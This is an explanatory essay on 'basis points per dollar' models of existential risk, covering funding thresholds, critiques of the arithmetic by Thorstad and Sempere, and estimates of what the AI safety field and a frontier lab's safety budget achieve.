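# Basis points per dollar: cost-effectiveness models of existential risk applied to an AI lab's safety spending

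## What "basis points per dollar" measures

Basis points per dollar measures how cheaply a project lowers existential risk. Grantmakers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how a given sum can do the most good, use it to compare projects as different as a vaccine platform and a fellowship for AI researchers. The unit caught on after a 2021 question on the movement's online forum.

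Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A dictatorship that never ended would count as such a loss, as would a world in which people lived on but had lost all say over their future. A war that killed a billion people would count only if civilisation never recovered. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such catastrophes could plausibly have a very high expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability) because the catastrophes are so large.

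People who use the term "existential risk" do not always count the same events. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (David Thorstad, 2023) models only extinction, partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Someone who mainly worries that AI systems will take control from humans without killing them starts from a higher risk and may rate the same project quite differently.

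A basis point (bp) is one hundredth of a percentage point, a probability of 1 in 10,000. Finance has long used the term for interest rates. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. Suppose a project costs $100 million and moves existential risk from 3.00% to 2.99%. It removes one basis point, and there are several equivalent ways to state the price:

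| Way of stating it | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost per basis point | $100 million |
| Basis points per billion dollars | 10 |
| Cost per microdoom | $1 million |
| Cost scaled up to one whole catastrophe (10,000 bp) | $1 trillion |

The last row only changes the scale. Nobody could buy the whole reduction at that price, because the cheap opportunities would run out long before then.

About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of extinction in the near future by one basis point saves 800,000 of them in expectation. In the toy project, that works out to $125 per life. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At $5,000 a life, a basis point would be worth $4 billion, not counting future generations. However, researchers can count malaria deaths with and without nets, while they have to rely on a model to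 estimate a drop in extinction risk from 3.00% to 2.99%.

### The formula

Most of these models come down to one line of arithmetic:

**basis points per dollar = 10,000 × r × f × s ÷ C**

Here *r* is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without the project. The relative reduction, *f*, is the fraction of that risk the project removes. The counterfactual share, *s*, is the part of the effect that would not have happened anyway, for example through another funder or another team a year later. *C* is the cost, and the factor of 10,000 converts probability to basis points. In the toy case, *r* is 3%, *f* is 1/300, *s* is 1 and *C* is $100 million.

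Someone who puts baseline existential risk at 20% but agrees about everything else gets 6.7 bp from the same project, at $15 million per basis point. If half the effect would have happened without the money, the cost doubles to $30 million. A low cost per basis point can therefore reflect either a high opinion of the project or a high estimate of existential risk, and readers can't tell which from the final figure.

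The baseline matters so much because basis points measure absolute reductions in risk. In Thorstad's examples, a 20% relative reduction takes a risk from 10% to 8%, while a 20% absolute reduction takes it from 30% to 10%. Evidence about a project, where it exists, usually concerns the relative reduction, such as the fraction of attacks a safeguard stops. To get basis points, the modeller has to multiply that fraction by the baseline risk, and informed people's estimates of that risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

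The number of basis points a project gains also depends on the other risks humanity faces. If a project eliminates a 1% risk of a catastrophic pandemic and nothing else threatens humanity, total risk falls from 1% to zero, a gain of 100 bp. If there is also an independent 99% risk from another source, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of 1 bp. The project multiplies humanity's chance of survival by the same factor in both cases, so some people prefer to measure that factor instead. I suspect basis points have remained in use largely because they are simpler.

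Multiplying separate guesses introduces an error when the quantities are correlated. Thorstad criticises a 2017 biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for this, because they guessed the level of risk and the size of the future separately, although a riskier future holds fewer expected lives. A similar error can arise with AI. Suppose alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the baseline risk is 2% and a research programme removes 1% of that risk. If it is hard, the baseline risk is 38% and the programme removes 0.1% of it. Multiplying the average risk (20%) by the average reduction (0.55%) gives a value of 11 bp for the programme. The correct method is to calculate the risk removed in each case and then average the results, which gives 2.9 bp.

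Inverting the ratio to dollars per basis point can also mislead. Suppose a $100 million project is equally likely to remove 2 bp or 0.02 bp of risk. It removes 1.01 bp on average, at a cost of about $99 million per basis point. But the average of the two possible costs per basis point, $50 million and $5 billion, is over $2.5 billion. A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should use the $99 million figure.

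### Average and marginal effect

Suppose a field has spent $1 billion and reduced existential risk by 20 basis points. Its average cost is $50 million per basis point. If the last $100 million reduced risk by only half a basis point, the marginal cost, or the cost of reducing risk further, is about $200 million per basis point. A donor deciding whether to give more needs the marginal figure, while the average is relevant to deciding whether the field should exist at all.

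We can ask what a lab's next safety dollar would achieve or what all its safety spending has achieved, and it is easy to use the figure for one to answer the other. The marginal rate, which is the risk reduction per additional dollar, helps a lab decide whether to hire ten more safety researchers. Multiplying that rate by the whole budget would understate what the safety department has achieved if the early hires did the most useful work.

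### Over what period?

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the period it covers is stated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) listed this alongside estimates of 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk, but gave no period for either. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%, but over the next 100 years. His caveat in the book, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, is that the purpose of such numbers is "to show the right order of magnitude".

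Two people who both put AI risk at 10% may be referring to different periods. A safety technique might remove 1% of AI risk for ten years and then become obsolete. If the 10% applies to this decade, the technique removes 10 bp. If it applies to this century and is spread evenly, the coming decade carries a risk of only about 1%, and the technique removes 1 bp. The cost per basis point differs tenfold solely because the estimates cover different periods.

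Thorstad separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe in each century, from cumulative risk, the chance that it happens at least once over a longer stretch. If the period risk *p* stays constant for *N* centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At Ord's estimate of about one in six per century for all causes together, the cumulative risk is 31% over two centuries and 84% over ten. Survival for a million years would be almost impossible at that rate, and raising its probability to even one basis point would require cutting the risk to about 0.09% in every century. Reducing cumulative risk by a basis point can therefore be far harder than reducing this century's risk by the same amount, which a well-run project might manage.

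The value of reducing this century's risk depends on the risk in later centuries. If the risk stays at one in six per century forever, reducing this century's risk by one basis point adds about 22 days to humanity's expected future. If the danger ends with this century and humanity then has a million safe years, the same reduction adds 100 years. The second scenario is an extreme form of the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

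The cost per year of life saved in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate rises two-thousandfold under different assumptions about the future, even though the programme's spending and its effect on this century's risk stay the same. They considered a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its starting level. At the top of their first range, a risk of about 2% per century, the programme would remove 2 bp per century at $125 billion per bp, more than a thousand times the price in the toy case. They still estimated a cost of only 12.5 cents per year of life saved, because they assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes, which raised the cost to $50. Confining the programme's effect to the present century raised it to $250.

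Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than its advocates think. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagrees in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). The unit's main attraction is that grantmakers can mostly set aside this disagreement when they compare one risk-reducing project with another. Two people who disagree sharply about how many humans will ever live can still rank projects by basis points, provided they mean the same period. Most people who quote figures seem to mean an absolute reduction over about the next hundred years, though many don't say so.

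### From grants to a company

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Its safety teams try to make the models behave as people intend, study their inner workings for signs of hidden goals, and test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. They also build the filters and monitoring that catch misuse after release. The lab's policy staff brief government officials, comment on draft laws, and argue for or against bills. They may also handle the company's political spending. People don't agree on which of these costs count as safety spending.

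A grantmaker can fund proposals or keep the money until next year, and the risk that a proposal would reduce generally comes from somewhere else. A lab's own work can add to the risk that its safety spending is meant to reduce. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it sell better, so the lab would have paid for some of it without considering extinction, which lowers the counterfactual share by an amount that is hard to guess. The relative reduction in risk, *f*, is just as hard to estimate. According to Fortune, Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, so anyone who estimates *f* for that work has to judge a method that nobody has found yet.

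The baseline is an even bigger problem, because the lab's own models are part of the risk. Suppose existential risk would be 9.80% if a certain lab had never existed, 10.00% with the lab but without its safety spending, and 9.95% with both. The safety budget has then removed 5 bp, but the company as a whole has added 15 bp. The lab's defenders would dispute the 9.80% figure. They would say that without this lab, a less careful competitor would have taken its place and the risk would have been 10.10%. On that view, the company has removed 15 bp, and the safety budget accounts for only a third of the benefit.

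Grantmakers created the unit to choose which projects to fund. Can it also describe the budget of a company that helps create the risk it is paying to reduce?

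## What grantmakers would pay for a basis point

To decide whether to fund a project, a grantmaker can compare its cost per basis point with a funding threshold, which is the most they would pay for a basis point. Proposed thresholds range from about $5 million to $20 billion or more, partly because the people proposing them were answering different questions.

### The 2021 question

In November 2021, a user posting as Linch on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much the movement should be willing to pay for a 0.01% cut in existential risk. Linch told readers to assume that the money came from a large sympathetic foundation such as Open Philanthropy, and counted as existential any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

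An agreed price per basis point could rule out whole causes. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, removing all of the asteroid risk is worth $1 million, and a programme that costs much more is not worth funding. Ord's figure for climate change is about one in a thousand, or 10 basis points, so a funder could pay up to $1 billion to remove all of that risk. A small asteroid project might still be worth funding. Linch imagined one that averts a tenth of the risk for $100,000, which is also $100 million per basis point.

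Linch's own answer was that the movement should fund a project at $100 million per basis point if the estimate is robust, and lean towards funding at $300 million if the chance won't come again. At $1 billion, Linch thought it should probably hold back for now but pay for research and provide seed funding, since richer donors might arrive later. Far above $10 billion, Linch would not fund the work and doubted that even studying it in depth was worthwhile.

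These figures came from one case. Linch knew of a project that people had come round to funding over the previous few years without learning anything important about it, and extrapolated backwards from there, but declined to name the project. Other respondents had their own routes:

- One guessed that existential risk over the next century was 10% if the movement kept its money (then about $50 billion), 10.13% if it lost $2 billion, and 17% if it lost everything. The $2 billion therefore buys 13 bp, at $154 million each. The same guesses imply an average cost of about $71 million over the whole $50 billion.
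- Another started at $50 million for well-directed money, then imagined taking $100 million away from existing organisations in exchange for a single basis point. The trade looked terrible, and the answer dropped to $25 million.
- A gut estimate of $1 billion came from someone who thought the movement was already funding much better projects but had little hope of scaling them up.
- Somebody else took a published hunch that grants for the long-term future are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants for global health, and worked backwards to $34–340 million. The respondent called this a wrong method.

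Most of these answers fall within a factor of ten of $100 million, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents could read one another's answers and knew the same few grantmakers. In September 2022 Linch added a warning that the figures were off the cuff and that later work might rely on them too heavily. Some later work did, including an unpublished list of prices for the movement's work that starts from Linch's estimate, which Nuño Sempere (2026) mentions in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*.

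Two better-known figures are much higher. A forum user called Khorton valued 7 billion lives at $5,000 each, the cost of saving a life with bed nets. That gives $3.5 billion per basis point, even for someone who cares little about future generations. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, cited $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

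Linch found Cotra's $20 billion figure baffling, since Open Philanthropy seemed to be turning down far cheaper projects. The figure was an estimate for one kind of work, not a cut-off for grants. The foundation wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb all of its money and still do a lot of good, so it estimated the cost of a large and fairly dependable option, research to speed up the response to new pathogens. The foundation intended the estimate to be conservative, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

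### Three meanings of a threshold

Sempere, a forecaster, wrote the 2026 piece for the charity evaluator SoGive, which commissioned it, several years before publishing it. Most usefully, it separates three things people mean by a dollar figure for a basis point.

To estimate what averting a basis point of extinction risk is worth, Sempere suggests valuing a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000, or more. If the 8 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, that range makes a basis point worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, excluding future generations.

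Another figure is the price at which reducing existential risk does as much good per dollar as a global health charity. Khorton's $3.5 billion is an example, as is Sempere's own 2021 answer of more than $70 billion, which also counted future people, discounted at 5% a year. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. With 10 billion people, $10,000 each and a rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion.

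The cheapest price on offer is what a funder would pay per basis point by giving the next dollar to the best project still short of money. Sempere argues that donors need this price when choosing among projects that reduce existential risk. When choosing between existential risk and health charities, they need the price at which reducing existential risk does as much good per dollar as health charities do.

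Sempere illustrates the difference with headphones. A good pair gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in productivity and mental health, and he would have paid $6,000 if he had no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, and good projects are available at $100 million per basis point. It could buy ten basis points. If it instead funded a project at $2 billion per basis point, it would get only half of one, even though that price is well under $3.5 billion and the project may be a better use of money than malaria nets. Using $3.5 billion as the benchmark, rather than the price of available alternatives, also inflates valuations of past work. An organisation that removed one basis point might say it had produced $3.5 billion of value, although a funder could have replaced its work for $100 million.

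The figures would converge if funders had unlimited money. They would buy the cheapest basis points first, then more expensive ones, until the next basis point cost as much as doing the same amount of good through a health charity. Funders with a fixed budget run out of money long before that, so they should set their threshold at the price of the last basis point they can afford. They should also allow for better projects that might appear next year, since they can wait to spend.

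| Proposed figure per basis point | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | A respondent in 2021 | Cheapest price on offer |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch | Cheapest price on offer, allowing for future donors |
| £750 million (about $1 billion) | SoGive | Median of other people's answers |
| $3.5 billion | Khorton | Price that matches health charities, counting only people alive now |
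| $20 billion | Cotra, for Open Philanthropy | Conservative cost of one large biosecurity programme |
| $70 billion and up | Sempere in 2021 | Price that matches health charities, counting future people |

SoGive ran into this problem when it tried to set a threshold. It began with its standard for health charities, £5,000 per life. At that rate, a basis point was worth between £4 billion and £2.5 × 10^55, depending on how many beings the future might hold, while all the money in the world is between £10^13 and £10^14. A threshold that nearly every project passes can't help anyone choose, so SoGive turned to the forum answers and tentatively adopted their median, £750 million. But its list combined the $25 million answer, an estimate of what money can buy, with Sempere's figures of $99 billion and above, which were estimates of what survival is worth. That makes the median hard to interpret,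 even if £750 million happens to be a sensible number. SoGive said its estimates were not robust enough for the most important decisions.

### Sempere's lower and upper thresholds

Sempere tried to avoid relying on other people's guesses. His lower threshold starts from a thought experiment in which everyone who funds work on existential risk spends all their money and the risk falls to zero. He reasons that this would be a good outcome, so these funders should gladly pay the same average price for any single basis point.

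The calculation needs two inputs. Sempere puts the available money at $3–15 billion. The bottom of that range reflects Open Philanthropy's fortune of around $10 billion, only part of which would go to existential risk, and the top allows for other donors. He puts total existential risk at 7–30% over roughly the next hundred years, which is 700 to 3,000 bp. The extremes are easy to work out:

- $3 billion ÷ 3,000 bp = $1 million per basis point
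- $15 billion ÷ 700 bp = $21 million per basis point

Sempere treats both inputs as probability distributions and divides one by the other, which gives a mean of $5.4 million per basis point and a range of $1.5–13.2 million. Funders should enthusiastically fund projects that cost less than this per basis point.

The threshold depends on how much money the funders have, not on which projects exist. If they had $100 billion, the same range of risk would give $33–143 million per basis point. Different assumptions about funders' wealth account for some of the gap between Sempere's figures and the 2021 answers. A friend of Linch's had done much the same calculation, dividing wealth by risk, but applied a discount because the next dollar achieves less than the average one, and got figures slightly below Linch's. Dividing the $50 billion that people then thought the movement had by Ord's one-in-six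 risk gives $30 million per basis point before any discount.

The baseline risk also cancels out if the funder uses the same figure for the project and the threshold, because doubling it halves both the project's cost per basis point and the threshold. A project therefore passes if the share of total existential risk it removes is larger than the share of the available money it uses. With $10 billion available, a $100 million project would have to remove at least 1% of all existential risk. Few grant proposals could credibly claim that, which is why Sempere treats the threshold as ambitious.

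Sempere bases the upper threshold on the most humanity could spend. Against an unmistakable threat, such as an asteroid on a collision course, the whole world might devote its output to survival for ten years. At about $100 trillion a year, that would be $1,000 trillion, or $100 billion for each of the 10,000 bp between certain doom and safety. Sempere doubts that people would ever coordinate like this against AI, pandemics or nuclear war. He instead imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10–100 million people at $20,000–200,000 a year each for 5–50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero.

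The middle of each range, on a multiplicative scale, is about 32 million workers earning $63,000 for 16 years. Their wages come to some $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point, which is also Sempere's median. His range runs from $400 million to $23 billion. The mean is higher, at $6.6 billion, because a few very expensive scenarios pull it up. (The $5.4 million for the lower threshold is a mean, and the corresponding median is $4.2 million.)

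The upper threshold is stricter than it first appears because it assumes a starting risk of 100%. If the same workforce removed a 10% risk, it would gain only 1,000 bp, at $32 billion each. Sempere also concedes that a limit on what civilisation can pay does not logically bind a small group of donors, who may care more about the future than most people do. He still uses the threshold as a warning sign. If a project's cost per basis point exceeds it, humanity as a whole could not solve the problem by doing more of the same, and the donor is probably funding something grossly inefficient or chasing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

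The two medians differ by a factor of 750. Linch's whole range and the other respondents' estimates of what money could buy lie between them, so the two thresholds can be used to decide only extreme cases. Sempere adds a benchmark in the middle, based on the cost-effectiveness of technical AI safety research, but using it requires an estimate of what that research has achieved.

### If later centuries stay dangerous

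Thorstad's objection applies to people who would pay more than Khorton's $3.5 billion for the sake of future generations. It doesn't affect Khorton's figure, which is based on the lives of people now alive, because those lives don't depend on what happens in the year 3000.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so humanity can expect the equivalent of four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

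Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Its value is *f* × *v*, whatever the initial risk *r*, so halving a 20% risk does as much good as halving a 2% risk. Each basis point is worth 0.0001 × *v*/*r*, so it is worth a hundredth as much to someone who puts the risk at 20% as to someone who puts it at 0.2%. People who campaign against existential risk usually think it is high, so in this model they should pay less for a basis point than people who think it is low.

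Lasting improvements help less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, a project that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths as much as one century. Cutting it by nine-tenths forever would be worth 45 centuries.

SoGive tried to use Thorstad's point to price a basis point. It assumed that humanity could last at most another 800,000 years, or 8,000 centuries, and that 10^14 beings who matter morally could live in that time. For humanity to have a one-basis-point chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to fall from one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a drop of 1,656 bp. At £5,000 per life, that chance is worth £50 trillion. SoGive divided this by 1,656 and got £30 billion for each basis point cut from the risk per century.

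That division treats every basis point as equally valuable, which is hard to justify. Cutting the risk from 1,667 bp per century to 1,666 leaves the chance of surviving 8,000 centuries at practically nil, and almost all of the gain comes from removing the last few basis points. The £30 billion is also the price of a cut sustained for 8,000 centuries, but SoGive presents it as the price of reducing this century's risk. SoGive marked the calculation as uncertain and asked readers for help with the maths.

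The main reply to Thorstad is the time of perils hypothesis, under which the danger soon passes. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and zero afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point raises the chance of surviving all three by 0.81 basis points, so most of the benefit remains.

Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could rescue the case for paying a great deal, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. He works out the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century under various assumptions. That is a cut of 200 bp, and dividing his results by 200 gives the value of one basis point in extra years for humanity:

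| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.8 years | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10 centuries | 0.2 years | 1.4 years | 13 years |
| 50 centuries | 18 days | 18 days | 19 days |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily to survive the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

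Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety soon rather weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would give their governments at most seven times as many people to protect, and Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a much bigger change than that. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand this century. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk becomes small. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology, and it assumes that societies allocate their resources well.

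Thorstad sets aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. This is a big omission for anyone pricing work on AI, because the technology could either cause a catastrophe or end the dangerous period.

Open Philanthropy had already accepted much of Thorstad's conditional claim. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if humanity kept living on Earth much as it does now, the benefit of reducing risk today would be "much more washed out". The foundation was not convinced that this smaller benefit would justify making existential risk its top priority. Its case for doing so depended on a future in which people, or computers running human minds, had spread to other star systems and become very hard to wipe out. Cotra investigated whether this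 was feasible and accepted odds of about 50/50.

Those odds matter because lasting safety would be so valuable. In the extreme case from earlier, where the danger ends with this century and a million safe years follow, one basis point adds 100 years to humanity's expected future. Even at a 10% chance, that scenario contributes 10 years per basis point, compared with 22 days if the risk stays at one in six forever. The value falls to Thorstad's level only if one is almost sure that lasting safety will never come. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that such confidence is unwarranted in either direction.

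The same reply argues that the risk might be constant but much lower than Thorstad supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which his fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at a tenth of that rate about 10,000. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, as if the risk were 0.018% a year, which is far closer to Ng's figure. A lower risk makes each basis point removed worth more but leaves fewer to remove. In Ord's simple model, these two effects cancel out for a project that removes a fixed share of the risk.

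Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, doubts that preventing extinction secures an average share of a vast future. Preventing extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but Grilo guesses that most of that probability shifts to worlds only slightly better than the ones where humans die out. The models behind the table rule this out by assuming that everyone who survives the dangerous period has the same prospects, however narrow the escape.

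## Models that divide the safety field's effect among its workers

To compare a project with a threshold, grantmakers need an estimate of how much risk it removes. For AI safety, one way to get an estimate is to guess how much risk the whole field removes and divide that among everyone who works in it. If 1,000 people together remove 50 basis points, each removes a twentieth of a basis point, or 5 microdooms. If each of them costs $500,000 over their time in the field, removing one basis point costs $10 million.

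Sempere prefers dividing the field's effect among its workers to starting with a single researcher, which would mean multiplying the chance that the researcher's approach is sound by the chance that it then makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. The second probability is so small that few people could say whether one in a million or one in a hundred million is more plausible. They may have an opinion, though, on whether the whole field has reduced risk by 0.1 or 2 percentage points.

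### Three ways of sharing it out

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum offers three models of what one safety worker achieves, measured in microdooms. Its author calls the models extremely naive and assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The diminishing-returns model imagines an ideal workforce of 100,000 people, who would remove 20 percentage points of risk. The actual workforce is 350. The field's effect grows with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling removes about the same amount. This formula fits the description and reproduces the published answer:

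**risk removed by *n* people = 20% × ln(1 + *n*) ÷ ln(100,001)**

The 351st person in the field removes 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. This estimate depends little on the field's ideal size, which nobody knows. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the estimate only to 35 microdooms. The current size affects it far more. A forum count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people in the field, and at that size the next person removes 16 microdooms.

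The curve is hard to believe at its lower end. It implies that the first person to work on AI safety removed 1.2 percentage points of existential risk alone, and that the first ten removed more than 4. A field of 350 people would remove 10.2 of the 20 points that 100,000 people could remove. The formula may still be a fair guide to the effect of small changes around the field's current size.

The Pareto model represents differences in talent with a Pareto distribution, a very lopsided distribution that economists often use for wealth. It assumes that the field's 350 people already remove 10 percentage points of risk, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. Someone at the 10th percentile removes 14 microdooms, the median person 31, and someone at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, so more than nine in ten people fall below the average. The published percentiles closely fit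 a curve on which the best person in the field alone removes 3.2 percentage points of risk and the top ten people account for about 70% of the total.

Under the linear model's assumptions, growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would remove another 10 percentage points of risk, and each recruit would contribute equally, removing about 10 microdooms.

The models give no costs. The table adds one, assuming that a career consists of five years at $100,000 a year:

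| Model | Microdooms per person | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, next person | 49 | $1 million |
| Pareto, median person | 31 | $1.6 million |
| Pareto, mean | 286 | $175,000 |
| Linear, next person | 10 | $5 million |

The mean of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, and it doesn't depend on the Pareto distribution. In the diminishing-returns model, the same 350 people have removed 10.2 points, or 291 microdooms each. The two models therefore give nearly the same estimate of the field's total effect, and 286 differs from 49 because the first is an average effect and the second is a marginal one.

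The linear model gives the lowest figure for the next recruit but predicts the largest benefit from expansion. Under the logarithmic model, growing from 350 to 10,000 people would remove only 5.8 points, because later recruits add little.

All of these figures also depend on a high baseline risk. Someone who puts AI risk at 5% can't believe that any workforce would remove 20 percentage points of it. If they think an ideal workforce would remove 5 points, the estimate falls from 49 microdooms to 12.

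### Sempere's research benchmark

Sempere used the same method for his middle benchmark, the price of technical AI safety research. A donor can always pay for more of it, for instance through MATS, a programme that trains new researchers under experienced mentors. His inputs are:

- The field has removed 0.01% to 2% of existential risk, in absolute terms (1 to 200 bp).
- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
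- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for 3 to 7 years on average.

Combining the inputs' extreme values gives a range of $315,000 to $10.5 billion per basis point. Sempere instead treats each input as a probability distribution, which gives a narrower range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion because the inputs are rarely all extreme at once.

The headcount is based on some evidence, a 2022 organisation-by-organisation count by 80,000 Hours that estimated 100 to 800 full-time workers. Sempere raised this because interest had grown since then and because some useful research goes by other names. The figure for risk removed is a judgement. He thought the effect was above 0.01%, because it was not completely insignificant, and definitely below 5%. An upper bound of 2% therefore seemed reasonable to him. The Pareto model uses 10%, five times that bound.

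SoGive suspected that the field might have removed more risk than this, with fewer people and much shorter careers. All of these would make a basis point cheaper. It also thought each person might cost more, which would make a basis point more expensive.

### Why the mean dwarfs the median

Sempere's model gives a median cost of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times as much. The mean is useless as a price because averaging costs per basis point can produce an arbitrarily large error. The same kind of averaging gave a misleading figure in the toy case of the $100 million project.

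Suppose a field has spent $800 million, and there are three equally likely possibilities for what it has achieved:

| Risk removed | Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bp | $8 million | 0.125 |
| 10 bp | $80 million | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 bp | $800 billion | almost 0 |

The mean cost is $267 billion per basis point, and nearly all of it comes from the last row. If the field achieved a tenth as much in that row, the mean cost would rise tenfold, to $2.7 trillion, but the expected reduction in risk would barely change. The mean of the last column would stay at about 0.046.

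The same thing happens in Sempere's simulation, where the cost per basis point becomes enormous whenever the draw for risk removed is very close to zero. The standard deviation is about $70 trillion, 750 times the mean of $93.8 billion, which suggests that a few draws, perhaps only one, produced most of that mean. Sempere generally recommends beta distributions for quantities that must lie between 0 and 1. If he fitted one to the range of 0.01% to 2% in the usual way, the true mean cost is infinite, and a second run of the simulation could produce a very different mean.

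Measuring basis points per million dollars instead of dollars per basis point solves the problem. The model's mean is then 0.136 and its median is 0.0374. Inverting the median gives $26.7 million per basis point again, because the middle scenario stays in the middle when the order reverses. But inverting the mean gives $7.4 million per basis point, not the mean cost of $93.8 billion. For any uncertain positive quantity, the average of the inverses is higher than the inverse of the average, and the gap grows with the uncertainty.

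As in the toy case, the funder should use the inverted mean, which here is $7.4 million. It is lower than the median because it gives full weight to the scenarios in which safety research has worked very well. Someone who doubts the upper tail of Sempere's distribution may reasonably prefer the median, which depends much less on that tail.

### A fixed percentage per doubling

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) presents a calculator built by a first-year university student choosing a career. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, 5% by default, instead of starting from the field's total effect.

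If *d* is the reduction per doubling, and effort grows from *E*₀ to *E*, the risk falls from *r* to:

***r* × (1 − *d*)^log₂(*E*/*E*₀)**

If each doubling of the field's effort lowers AI risk by 5% of its current level, 1% more effort lowers it by about 0.074%. At 10% per doubling, the reduction is about 0.15%. If AI risk is 10%, those reductions are worth 0.74 and 1.5 basis points. Hazem puts the field's total effort at about 15,000 researcher-years, so 1% more would be 150 researcher-years. At $100,000 each, they would cost $15 million, or about $20 million per basis point at the 5% rate.

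The idea of measuring progress by doublings predates the calculator. Effective altruists often judge a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share is roughly constant under logarithmic returns. In the forum's diminishing-returns model, a doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of a 20% risk, or 6% of it, which is close to Hazem's default. According to the tractability post, however, the share could vary by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between the problems people usually analyse.

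Hazem traces the 5% figure to the comments on a 2022 forum post about the value of a safety career, and writes that "Nobody has measured it empirically." A commenter suggested thinking in doublings, and said the post's results would be similar but a bit smaller if each doubling of cumulative effort reduced risk by 5–10% in relative terms. The commenter gave this range as an illustration, without evidence, and 5% became the calculator's default four years later.

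The commenter was also talking about cumulative effort, which is easy to confuse with staff. Hazem slips into "per doubling of staff" when replying to readers. Suppose a field has built up 5,000 researcher-years and employs 1,100 people. If it doubles its staff for one year, it ends the year with 7,200 researcher-years instead of 6,100. That is about a quarter of a doubling, so the extra staff lower the risk by 1.2%, not the 5% a reader would expect after confusing staff with cumulative effort.

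The rest of the calculator models one student who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until AI that can do the job arrives. Because beginners produce less, those years count as 1.7 years of an average researcher's work. Hazem assumes a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the post, and a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe. These inputs imply that the student removes about 0.019 microdooms. At $100,000 a year, that is $1.9 billion per basis point.

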